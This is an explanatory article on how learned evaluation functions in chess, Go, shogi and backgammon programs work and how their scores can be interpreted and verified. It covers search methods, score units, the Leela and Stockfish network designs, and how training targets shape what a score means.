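# How learned evaluation functions in game-playing AI can be interpreted and verified

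## What an evaluation function does and when its score is correct

An evaluation function scores a position in a game without playing the game out to the end. Programs for chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess), checkers and backgammon all rely on one. Chess programmers used to write these functions by hand, counting the pieces and adding small bonuses for well-placed ones. The strongest programs today use a neural network, a large formula whose numbers come from training on examples. The programs became stronger, but their scores became harder to interpret, because a network may hold millions of unlabeled numbers, whereas a programmer can look up why a handwritten rule subtracts half a pawn for a weak pawn.

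Interpreting an evaluation function means finding out what in the position produces its score, and verifying it means checking whether that score is correct. Both tasks depend on how the program uses the score and on how "correct" is defined.

### Why programs stop before the end

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole board and there are no dice or hidden cards. In every chess position, therefore, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The result that a position leads to if both sides play perfectly is called its game-theoretic value. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that this is an existence theorem, which guarantees that every position has such a value but gives no practical way to find it.

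In principle, a machine could compute a position's value from the game tree with a procedure called minimax. The current position is the root of the tree, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, until the game ends. The machine marks each ending as a win, draw or loss for White and works backward. It gives each earlier position the best value for White among the positions one move later if White is to move, and the worst if Black is to move.

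The game tree is too large to search completely. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position in chess, which gives about a thousand ways for each side to make one move. Over a game of 40 moves by each side, that makes 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The tree for Go is far larger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, estimates that a typical chess game has 35 legal moves per position and lasts 80 turns, while a typical Go game has 250 and lasts 150. These figures give roughly 10^123 lines for chess and 10^360 for Go.

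A few games have a simple, exact evaluation function. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the numbers of matches in the piles are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. A program that uses this rule needs to look only one move ahead. Shannon thought chess would probably never have anything so simple.

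So programs search only some moves deep, score the positions where they stop, and pass those scores back up the tree as if they were final results.

Suppose White must choose between moves A and B, and the search stops after Black's reply. Positive scores favour White. Move A allows replies that the evaluation function scores at +3 and -1, and move B allows replies scored at +1 and +0.5. Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth -1, B is worth +0.5, and White plays B. If the function wrongly scores the -1 position at +2, the search values A at +2 and White plays A instead. Black's reply then leaves White in the position that is really worth -1.

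One wrong score out of four has made White choose the wrong move. But if an error of the same size raised the +3 to +6 instead, White would still play B, because Black would never allow that position. The harm an error does depends on where in the tree it occurs, so the average size of a function's errors is a poor guide to how badly it will play.

It also matters when the search stops. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces includes White's gain but not the coming loss. Shannon therefore held that such a function applies only to "relatively quiescent positions", with no exchange in progress. Traditional chess programs follow this advice by playing out pending captures in a small extra search before scoring the position. A tester who uses positions from the middle of an exchange is testing such a function on positions it was not designed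 to score.

### Alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax with less work. In the example, let the program examine B first and find that it is worth +0.5. It then turns to A and meets the reply scored at -1. Whatever the other reply to A may be, A is now worth -1 at most, so the program skips it. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest in chess, adds many riskier shortcuts that drop or shorten unpromising lines. Its FAQ puts the result, for version 15.1 (2022) at high depths, at about 1.5 moves considered per position, and admits the price: the program overlooks some short checkmates that plain minimax would find sooner. What alpha-beta needs from the score is correct comparisons. Minimum and maximum depend only on order, so one could double every score, or cube it, and pure alpha-beta would still choose the same move. (Some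 of the shortcuts do depend on the scale, because they assume a limit on how far a score can change in one move.)

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a lopsided tree, one path at a time. In AlphaGo, each pass starts at the root and keeps choosing the move with the largest Q + u. Q is the average of the scores found below that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that a second network, the policy network, assigned to the move beforehand, and N is the number of earlier visits. A promising move that has rarely been visited gets a large bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate. At the edge of the tree, the program scores the position and includes that score in the average for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most. The number of positions examined, called nodes or visits, is the usual measure of how much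 a program has searched.

Averaging works in a game with an opponent because the search also chooses Black's moves and favours replies that are good for Black. With one visit to each reply in the example, A averages +1 and B only +0.75, so A seems better. Once nine out of ten visits below A go to the reply scored at -1, A's average is -0.6 and B is ahead. With enough visits, the averages approach the minimax values.

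MCTS therefore needs scores whose averages are unbiased. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, argued that averaging suits neural networks. A network makes odd mistakes on individual positions, and averaging tends to cancel them, while alpha-beta passes the biggest ones up to the root, as with the misjudged -1 above. This argument holds only for mistakes that differ from position to position. If a network overrates every position with a blocked centre, and all the lines below a move lead to blocked centres, averaging does not reduce the error. Neural networks can also be used with alpha-beta, as Stockfish now does.

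### Three senses of "correct"

A score can be correct in the sense that it matches the position's game-theoretic value, which is the result under perfect play. In chess this value can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so "slightly better for White" has no meaning in this sense. Shannon imagined two perfect players who look at the pieces for a moment and then, without making a move, either agree to a draw or one of them resigns.

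A score can be correct as a forecast of the average result when players of a particular kind continue from the position. The correct score then depends on the players. For the same endgame, 90% might be correct for a grandmaster against an equal and 55% for a beginner against another beginner. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues distinguished v*, the value under perfect play, from v^p, the expected result when both sides choose moves by a policy p. They would have liked to estimate v*, but they trained their network to estimate v^p for their strongest policy.

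Finally, a score can be correct in the sense that it guides the search to good moves, which it can do without being very accurate. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the scores of the backgammon program TD-Gammon were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, where an ordinary win counts one point. Choosing moves at master level often depends on much smaller differences, yet the program did it consistently. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between are only one move apart and so similar that the network's errors are about the same for all of them. If the true values of two positions are 0.30 and 0.26 and the network returns 0.42 and 0.38, both scores are too high by 0.12, but the better move still ranks first.

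A program can also play badly when its scores are correct. In 1959, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* considered a program with two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Suppose the program has stored every such position with a winning score, and each score is correct under perfect play. Because every legal move leads to another winning position, all the moves look equal, and the program can move its kings around without getting any closer to the win. Samuel reduced a score slightly for each turn between its position and the present one, so that a quick win outranks a slow one. The program then plays better, even though two equally won positions receive different scores, which is wrong as a description of perfect play.

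A score can fail in every sense at once. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game between the program Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The pawns were locked, but Rybka was ahead in material, and its evaluation rated a draw by repetition as worse than playing on, so it avoided the draw and lost.

### Units: pawns, probabilities and Elo

The traditional unit of chess scores is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. A score of +100 once meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. The unit is awkward because its steps are unequal. As LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, a side that is one pawn down can usually hold, a side two pawns down is mostly lost, and between ten pawns and eleven there is no difference at all. (LCZero, or Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.)

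Stockfish's scores are no longer tied to material. A change in November 2022, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), rescaled them so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against Stockfish itself at a fixed, fairly fast time limit. The developers refit the scale as the program improves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit on 109 million positions, after which 78 centipawns on the old scale became roughly 100. Scores from two versions of Stockfish are therefore not in the same unit, even when both versions evaluate the position alike.

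The winning chances that a centipawn score implies depend on the players as much as on the engine version. The forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the formula that the chess site Lichess uses to convert centipawns into winning chances, which gives about 59% at +100. Stockfish's curve gives a 50% chance of a win and almost 50% of a draw at +100, for an expected score of nearly 75% if a draw counts half.

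Expected score doesn't show how likely a draw is. A position that both sides win equally often and a position that neither side can win both have an expected score of 50%. Since July 2019, LCZero's networks have therefore given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In one sample output these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which gives an expected score of 55.7%. The same line of output reports 33 centipawns.

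The extra detail can change how a whole game is assessed. In game 53 of the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onward, while LCZero's network kept the probability of a draw below one half until about move 50. The game was drawn, but a single result can hardly refute a probability, so the draw doesn't show which evaluation was right. Stockfish's 0.0 may have been correct for perfect play while LCZero's probabilities were a fair forecast for two fallible programs.

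Elo measures the strength of a player, not the value of a position. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts their match score by the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400)), so a player with a 230-point lead is expected to score 79%. Draws shrink rating differences, so a convincing match victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws amounts to only about 60 points. Because Elo rates the whole program, a better search can raise it without any change to the evaluation function.

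### From weighted sums to neural networks

Shannon's sample evaluation was a weighted sum. For each side, it counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracted the other side's total. The multipliers, such as 9 for a queen, are the weights.

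A neural network computes many such sums in layers. Its inputs describe the board, for instance with a 1 if a white knight is on a certain square and a 0 if not. Each node in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the score. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a chosen target. During play the weights stay fixed and the activations change with the position. A network that scores positions is called a value network. Many programs instead use one network with two outputs, a value head for the score and a policy head for the move probabilities.

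Without the bending, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, which must give a feature the same value in every position. In backgammon, for example, no fixed weight can express the value of holding the point numbered 7, which Tesauro explains is an asset while a player still has checkers to bring home and a liability once the other checkers are home.

Some recent networks add an operation called attention. For each square, the network uses the current activations to compute how much information to take from every other square, then combines the information in those proportions. A bishop's square can therefore receive information from the far end of its diagonal in a single step. The proportions change from position to position, although the network's weights stay the same.

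### A short history

Samuel's checkers program also scored positions with a weighted sum, but it adjusted the weights itself. One copy of the program changed its weights as it played against a second copy with fixed weights. When the first copy won, the second copied its weights. Good amateurs found the resulting program "tricky but beatable". Neural networks first succeeded in backgammon. Tesauro's Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games, won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and its version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Chess programmers kept their handwritten functions for another two decades because alpha-beta search needs millions of scores per second and neural networks were too slow.

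In Go, where nobody had written a good evaluation function by hand, AlphaGo combined a value network with MCTS and beat the European champion 5-0. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess without learning from human games. In 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish 8 and lost none, although it searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish searched 70 million. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, described NNUE, a network for shogi programs that is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The program updates the network's first layer after each move instead of recomputing it, and the network ran about as fast as the weighted sums shogi programs then used. Stockfish's developers adopted the design in August 2020, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo over the handwritten function in two test matches totaling 100,000 games. The developers deleted the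 handwritten function three years later.

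## How a network turns a position into a score

AlphaZero, LCZero (Leela for short) and the Go program KataGo use large networks, which is practical because MCTS examines relatively few positions. Stockfish needs a small, fast network (NNUE) for its alpha-beta search.

### AlphaZero's policy-value network

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and computes (p, v) = f(s). The list p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result for the player to move, from -1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The expected score is (v + 1)/2, so v = 0.2 means an expected score of 60%.

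The input is a stack of planes, which are grids with one number per square. One plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Twelve such planes cover the six kinds of piece on both sides. More planes hold earlier positions, castling rights and other facts that the pieces on the board don't show.

The planes go into a deep body of convolutional layers. Each layer recomputes every square's activations from its own previous activations and those of its immediate neighbours, using the same weights for every square. This suits Go better than chess, because stones in Go mostly affect the stones next to them. According to the Leela project's *Transformer Progress* (2024), information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop can cover that distance in one move. A small policy head then computes p and a small value head computes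 v, both from the activations of the body's last layer.

MCTS uses v in the average Q that it keeps for every move. For a move a with N(s,a) visits,

Q(s,a) = (sum of v(s') over the visited positions s' below a) / N(s,a),

where the program flips the sign of v whenever the opponent is to move in s'. After a search, the score on the user's screen is such an average over thousands of outputs. To see what the network itself computes for the position on the board, a tester has to limit the search to one node.

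The policy head's probabilities enter through the bonus for rarely visited moves, which in full is

U(s,a) = c · p(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a)),

with c a constant. Take c = 1 and 100 visits in all. A move with a prior probability of 0.40 and 39 visits gets a bonus of 0.40 × 10 / 40 = 0.10. A move with a prior of 0.05 and 4 visits gets 0.05 × 10 / 5, which is also 0.10, so the next visit goes to whichever has the higher Q. With 10,000 visits in all, divided in about the same proportions, both bonuses shrink to 0.01. Much smaller differences in Q are now enough to decide where the search goes.

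Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, conclude that the value head matters more than the policy head. They write that the program would play almost at random if a random function replaced the value head, but would be only somewhat weaker if the policy head gave every move the same probability. They offer this as an intuitive explanation of the formulas and report no experiment. How far it holds must depend on the amount of search. With a single visit there is no Q to compare, so the program plays the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. Neumann and Gros gave their programs 300 visits per move in small games such as Connect Four, which has at most seven legal moves, so even a uniform policy could give each move about 40 visits. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, it could give each move about one, and losing the policy head would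 probably weaken the program far more.

### Leela's transformer

Leela's first networks used AlphaZero's convolutional design. Since 2022 the project has also trained transformers, the attention-based networks that language models use. Researchers have studied one of them, T82, more closely than the others. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes T82 as having 109 million weights in 15 layers, with 24 attention heads per layer.

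T82 treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit a transformer processes, much as a language model treats a word. The program first turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, and labels the pieces "own" and "opponent's" instead of white and black, so the network doesn't have to learn everything twice. The input for each square gives the piece on it, other details such as castling rights, and 64 yes/no entries showing which squares some piece could reach from there in one move. Weighted sums turn this input into 768 numbers per square, and each later layer replaces them with new ones.

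In each layer, an attention head computes a relevance number for every pair of squares i and j:

e(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d.

The lists q(i) and k(j) are weighted sums of the activations on the two squares, and d is the length of each list (32 in T82). The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function converts the relevance numbers into shares that add up to one, by raising e (2.718...) to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. If there were only three squares, with relevance numbers 2, 0 and 0, square i would take 79% of its new information from the first and just under 11% from each of the others. After the attention heads, a small two-layer network processes each square separately.

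Leela's developers added a component of their own, called smolgen. It compresses the whole position into a short list of numbers, uses that list to compute an extra term for each pair of squares, and adds the term to e(i,j) before the softmax. The developers reasoned that distant squares should exchange little information when locked pawns block the lines between them, and a lot when the lines are open. They estimate that smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50% larger and slows it down by 10%.

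The value head reduces the 768 numbers for each square to 32, joins the 64 lists into a single list of 2,048 numbers, and passes it through a small network with three outputs. Softmax turns these outputs into the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. For example, outputs of 1.0, 0.8 and -0.5 become 49%, 40% and 11%. AlphaZero's v is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, here 0.38, and the expected score is 69%.

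In such a network, a pawn's value can depend on where the other pieces stand, which a weighted sum with fixed piece values cannot capture. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) tested CF-240M, a 243-million-weight relative of Leela's networks, on a position in which Black can trap a white rook by pushing a pawn. The network gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 54.1% chance of a draw, for an expected score of 67%. Removing the white pawn on b2 made the trap impossible, and Black's expected score fell to 56% even though White had one pawn fewer. A weighted sum that gives a white pawn on b2 a fixed value for White would have raised Black's score.

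T82's score can also depend on how the position arose, because its input normally includes the previous seven positions. Jenner and colleagues replaced this history with zeros, with copies of the current board, and with invented moves. Usually the output hardly changed, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. They then retrained the network slightly to ignore the history, without weakening it. Someone who tests the unmodified T82 on a position without the preceding moves may therefore get a different score from the one it gave during the game.

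*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents this family of networks as a general design for chess and uses it both to play and to predict human moves. It calls Smolgen's procedure Geometric Attention Bias. The value head is simpler than T82's. It averages the final activations over the 64 squares and computes the three outputs from that average. The policy head computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. It scores a move by multiplying the starting square's first list by the destination square's second.

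Monroe and colleagues ran their human-prediction network on 30,000 positions to find out what the two terms of the relevance number, the bias and the dot product, contribute. The bias term for a given square was similar from one position to the next (an average correlation of 0.77), but almost uncorrelated between different squares of the same position (0.005). For the dot product, the correlations were 0.23 across positions and 0.82 between squares. So the bias mostly encodes where a square lies and which squares it connects to, and the dot product mostly encodes what matters in the position as a whole.

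They also trained small networks of about four million weights with and without the bias term. Compared with a plain encoding of each square's location, the term raised the share of game results that the value head predicted correctly by only 0.3 percentage points, but it added 83 Elo to the network's play. The policy head also improved, so not all of the Elo gain came from the value head. Still, a tester who looked only at the accuracy of predicted results would have missed most of the difference.

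### How well Leela plays without search

A program can choose a move using only the network in two ways. It can play the move the policy head rates highest, which takes one evaluation. Or it can try each legal move, score the resulting position with the value head and play the move with the best result. This second method takes about 20 evaluations and amounts to a search one move deep, although researchers still call it play without search.

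| Network | Elo, policy head chooses | Elo, value head chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1620 | 1853 |
| Leela-CNN (convolutional) | 2096 | 2168 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight transformer | not tested | 2299 |
| Leela-CF (transformer) | 2374 | 2466 |

The AlphaZero ratings are the ones Monroe and Chalmers quote, and the others come from Monroe and colleagues. Both papers fix DeepMind's transformer near the middle of the scale at 2299, so the ratings can be compared with one another but not with human ratings. Against people on the chess site Lichess, that network reached a blitz rating of 2895. Leela-CF beats it by 75 points with the policy head and 167 with the value head, for expected match scores of 61% and 72%.

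A Leela bot that plays only the policy head's moves, with a network slightly smaller than T82, has reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess. Jenner and colleagues place this clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. Leela-CF is a stronger network than T82. Its size and computation per position match the figures the Lc0 project gave for BT4, its best network in February 2024. The 2026 comparison includes no later network.

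The value head chooses better moves than the policy head in every network that has both ratings. Lc0 (2024) found the same with tactical puzzles from Lichess, where a network had to find every move of the solution. Choosing by value typically added about 150 Elo. The gap narrows from 233 points for AlphaZero to 92 for Leela-CF, perhaps because a better policy head already ranks the moves much as one move of lookahead would.

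Search also makes up for part of a network's weakness. Without search, Leela-CF's policy head is 278 points stronger than Leela-CNN's. When Monroe and colleagues put both networks into the full Leela program, the lead fell to a little over 100 points at each of three time limits. Some of the drop may come from draws, which are more common between strong programs. Leela with the new networks later won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

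### Outputs that people can read directly

A user can't tell from an expected score of 69% why the position is good or how long a win would take. Some networks have additional outputs that provide part of this information. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes Leela's moves-left head, which predicts how many more moves the game will last. The search can use this prediction to choose the quicker of two wins, and so avoid the aimless play that Samuel foresaw in his checkers program.

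KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, has a network that estimates the final score as well as the probability of winning. It also estimates who will own each intersection on the board, on a scale from certainly Black to certainly White. A Go player can read this ownership map without knowing anything about neural networks. If the map shows that the intersections under a group of black stones will almost certainly belong to White, the network predicts that White will capture the group.

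Comparing the ownership and score outputs also provides a simple check. Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of points they own at the end, and White receives a fixed bonus for moving second. An ownership value of +1 means Black is certain to own a point, and -1 means White is. If the values across the board add up to +12 and the bonus is 7.5, Black should win by 4.5 points on average. If the score output is 15 points, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

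KataGo predicts the ownership map separately from the winning probability and does not use the map to calculate that probability. When it gives Black a low chance of winning and its map shows a dead black group, the group is a plausible reason for the low chance. Confirming this would require changing the position or the network's activations and checking whether the probability changes.

### NNUE: storing a sum and updating it

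NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, explains the network that Stockfish used in 2021, which is simpler than the current one but is based on the same idea.

The network's inputs are answers to yes/no questions such as "Is my knight on f3 while my king is on g1?" There are 64 possible squares for the king and 640 combinations of another piece and its square. Including one unused entry per king square, left over from shogi, the list has 41,024 entries. The network uses two of these lists, one from each king's point of view. At most 30 answers in each list can be yes, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

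Each question has its own 256 weights. The first layer adds up the weights of all the questions answered yes, and the program stores the total. A normal move changes two answers, since the piece leaves one square and arrives on another, and a capture changes three. The program can therefore subtract one or two sets of weights from the stored total and add one, instead of summing as many as 30 sets again. It has to rebuild the total only when a king moves, because that changes all the questions in that king's list.

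Take a toy network with two weights per question instead of 256, and a stored total of [5, -2]. A knight moves from a square whose weights are [1, 3] to one whose weights are [4, 1]:

[5, -2] - [1, 3] + [4, 1] = [8, -4].

The network then clips the total, replacing negative numbers with zero, which gives [8, 0]. With output weights [2, 1], the score is 2 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 16. Before the move, the clipped total was [5, 0] and the score was 10, so the move raised the score by 6.

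Clipping makes the value of the knight move depend on the other pieces, because the second number in the stored total affects the toy network's score only while it is above zero. If the other pieces had made the stored total [5, 6], the same move would have changed the total to [8, 4] and raised the score from 16 to 20, a gain of only 4.

The real network clips every number to the range from 0 to 127 and joins the totals of the two kings into a list of 512 numbers, starting with those of the player whose turn it is. The list then passes through two layers of 32 numbers each to produce the score. Because of the clipping, the program can't use the subtract-and-add shortcut for these later layers and must compute them in full for every position. This is why they are small, with about 17,500 weights compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

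All the arithmetic uses whole numbers, which processors handle quickly and which keep the updates exact. If the program takes the knight move back, it subtracts [4, 1], adds [1, 3] and returns to [5, -2]. With fractions, small rounding errors could accumulate over millions of updates.

The 2021 network received no information about castling rights, en passant captures or the 50-move rule, so it gave the same output to two positions that differed only in whether White could still castle, even if one was a win and the other a draw. Stockfish adjusted the output afterward for the 50-move rule and relied on its search to account for castling and en passant. The network's output and Stockfish's evaluation are therefore different numbers, and testers should record which one they measured.

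### Stockfish's networks from 16.1 to 19

By 2025 the first layer had grown from 256 sums per king to 3,072, according to Stockfish's source code from before the latest redesign. The network also had eight sets of later layers. The program picked one based on the number of pieces on the board, so a capture could change the weights used for the next position.

Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the handwritten evaluation. Its release notes also describe a second, much smaller network for easily decided positions, which in practice meant those with a large difference in material.

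Version 18 (January 2026) added threat inputs. The developers' description, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), defines them as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second, such as a white bishop on b5 and a black knight on c6. The older inputs related each piece only to a king, so the small later layers had to compute from the sums which pieces attacked each other. Threat inputs provide that information at the start. In the developers' test matches against the previous version, the new network gained about 2 Elo at the shortest time limit, 4 at a longer one and 7 at the longest.

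The developers then revised the inputs several times within a few months. In February 2026 they removed threats against kings, which saved 13 megabytes and some updating work with no measurable loss of strength, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) describes an input they added in April for a pawn directly in front of another pawn.

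In May they removed the small network, although the program did slightly worse without it in two long series of test games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) gives their reasoning. The small network had never received threat inputs and was a burden to maintain. Removing it made the program 2.5% slower, which should have lowered its Elo by more than the tests showed, so the large network's better scores must have made up for part of the slowdown. In one test game that supported this, the version with the small network misjudged a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be broken down, because the difference in material meant that the small network was used to score every position.

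Version 19 (September 2026) therefore has a single network. Stockfish's release notes also list quantization-aware training and new "pawn-pair features", which they don't define. Training adjusts weights by small fractions, but the finished program stores them as whole numbers, and rounding millions of weights changes the scores. Quantization-aware training imitates this rounding during training so that the weights still work well afterward. According to the notes, the release as a whole is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. Measurements on the 2021 network, or on the two networks in versions 16.1 to 18, may not apply to this one.

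### What each design leaves to the search

In 2021, Stockfish examined about 50 million positions per second with its network and Leela about 40,000, according to cp4space. Stockfish 18 exceeds 500 million on the most powerful hardware, according to its notes. The networks differ even more in the arithmetic they need per position. Leela-CF needs 7.6 billion operations, about 200,000 times as many as the roughly 36,000 that the 2021 NNUE needed. Leela partly makes up for this by running on graphics cards, which do far more arithmetic per second than ordinary processors.

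Stockfish's developers repeatedly have to choose between scoring positions more accurately and examining more of them. In August 2026 they tested a network whose first layer produced fewer zeros, so the program could skip fewer multiplications and ran more slowly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) lists the results. The new network was ahead by about 4 Elo when both sides could examine the same number of positions. In fast timed games it was behind by less than 1 Elo over 376,800 games, and in the slowest games it was ahead by about 2. The developers adopted it. Which network has the better evaluation function therefore depends on whether a test limits positions or time.

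NNUE's few layers leave tactics largely to the search. The network gives a rough score, and alpha-beta search plays a sacrifice through to find out whether it works. Leela's 15 layers handle some of the tactics before the search begins, and Jenner and colleagues found that T82 represents future moves. Leela also computes its chances of a draw inside the network, while Stockfish derives them afterward with a formula that its developers fit to games between versions of the program. The update in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) used 3.1 million of these games.

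NNUE is easier to recompute by hand than Leela's transformer, and each of its first-layer weights applies to an input that a chess player can understand. But these weights feed into thousands of unlabelled sums, whose effect depends on clipping. In Leela's transformer, the activations remain tied to individual squares through all 15 layers, so a researcher can examine what the network has stored for a particular square, such as f6. Smolgen makes the transformer harder to interpret because the exchange of information between any two squares depends on the whole board.

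More search doesn't correct every error a small network makes. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress against Stockfish. Without search, CF-240M gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and put 92.8% of its policy on the only move that held. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored the position at +7, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves before the game ended in a draw. In a fortress, the positions at the end of a long line look much like those at the start, so a network that overrates one of them tends to overrate them all. Leela's developers chose this game as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often such errors occur. Version 18 of Stockfish evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, according to Stockfish's notes, which include no figures.

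## What the training target makes the score mean

Training adjusts a network's weights to bring its output closer to a target, so the score is a prediction of that target. The target may be the result of games the program plays against itself, the result of games between players that don't change, or the score another program gave the position. Two networks trained on different targets can therefore score the same position differently even if training succeeded for both.

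### Results of self-play games

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game, choosing its moves by MCTS. For each position it stores how the search divided its visits among the moves and how the game ended. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, and plays new games with the adjusted network. Silver and colleagues define the loss for one position as

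l = (z - v)² - π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term trains the value head. Here v is the network's score and z is the final result for the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Suppose v = 0.2, an expected score of 60%. The value loss is (1 - 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player wins, 0.04 if they draw and 1.44 if they lose.

The second term trains the policy head. The list π gives each move's share of the search's visits, and p gives the network's probabilities. If the search gave two moves 70% and 30% of its visits and the network gave them 50% each, the term is 0.69. It reaches its minimum, 0.61, when the network also gives them 70% and 30%. In the last term, θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant that sets how much this sum counts. The term discourages large weights and so helps prevent overfitting, as the textbook *Learning to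 Play* (2026) explains. An overfitted network has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones.

Squared error makes v an average, because each result pulls v towards itself in proportion to its distance from v. Suppose games from one kind of position end in 50% wins, 20% draws and 30% losses, scored as 1, 0 and −1. At v = 0.2, the wins pull upward with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while the draws and losses pull downward with 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.40. The pulls cancel, so training leaves v at 0.2, the average result. The average value loss there is still 0.76, because no single forecast can match a win, a draw and a loss. A high value loss may therefore mean that the network is bad or only that the results are hard to predict.

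The score predicts the average result of games between particular players. In AlphaZero's case, both players are recent versions of the program that search before each move and play some moves at random to vary the training games. The score still predicts results for players who search, even when a tester limits the program to one node.

A forecast of the program's own results can differ from the game-theoretic value even when training has worked perfectly. Suppose the defender in a drawn endgame has only one saving move, and the program finds it in 80% of its games. The attacker's average result is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the correct forecast is 0.2, while the game-theoretic value is 0. Now suppose White can win a position, but only by a plan that the program never finds. Every training game from that position ends in a draw, so the network learns to output 0 and its value loss there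 is zero. More games won't correct the score unless the program finds the plan, either by searching deeper or through one of its random moves.

Leela's networks learn in the same way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) says that the value head learns from the game's final result and the policy head from how often the search visited each move. Because their targets differ, the two heads can disagree about a position. They disagree in most of the puzzles where the researchers found the solution in T82's middle layers but not in its chosen move.

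### Results between fixed players

For AlphaGo in 2016, DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human experts, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind then kept this policy fixed and trained a value network to predict who would win if the policy played both sides without searching.

Silver and colleagues first trained their network on complete human games from the KGS Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so a network can predict the result by recognizing the game. They found that theirs had memorized results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games it had not seen.

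They therefore generated about 30 million new games. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The network that imitated humans played the first U - 1 moves, the program played one legal move completely at random, and the improved policy played the rest. Only the position after the random move and the game's result went into the training set. The random move added variety. Because the improved policy chose every later move, the result was a fair sample of what the value network had to predict.

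| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position per self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The new positions came from different players as well as separate games, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.234 doesn't measure the benefit of separate games alone. The gap between the two columns is better evidence of that benefit because it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which means the network had almost stopped memorizing.

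A value network trained on games of the improved policy worked better inside AlphaGo than one trained on games of the policy that imitated humans. For each position it scored, AlphaGo averaged the value network's forecast with a second one, the result of a game played out from that position by a much weaker but faster policy. In DeepMind's tournament, the program was rated 2890 with both forecasts, 2177 with the value network alone, and 2416 with the fast games alone. The two forecasts were about different players, and their errors apparently differed enough that averaging cancelled some of them.

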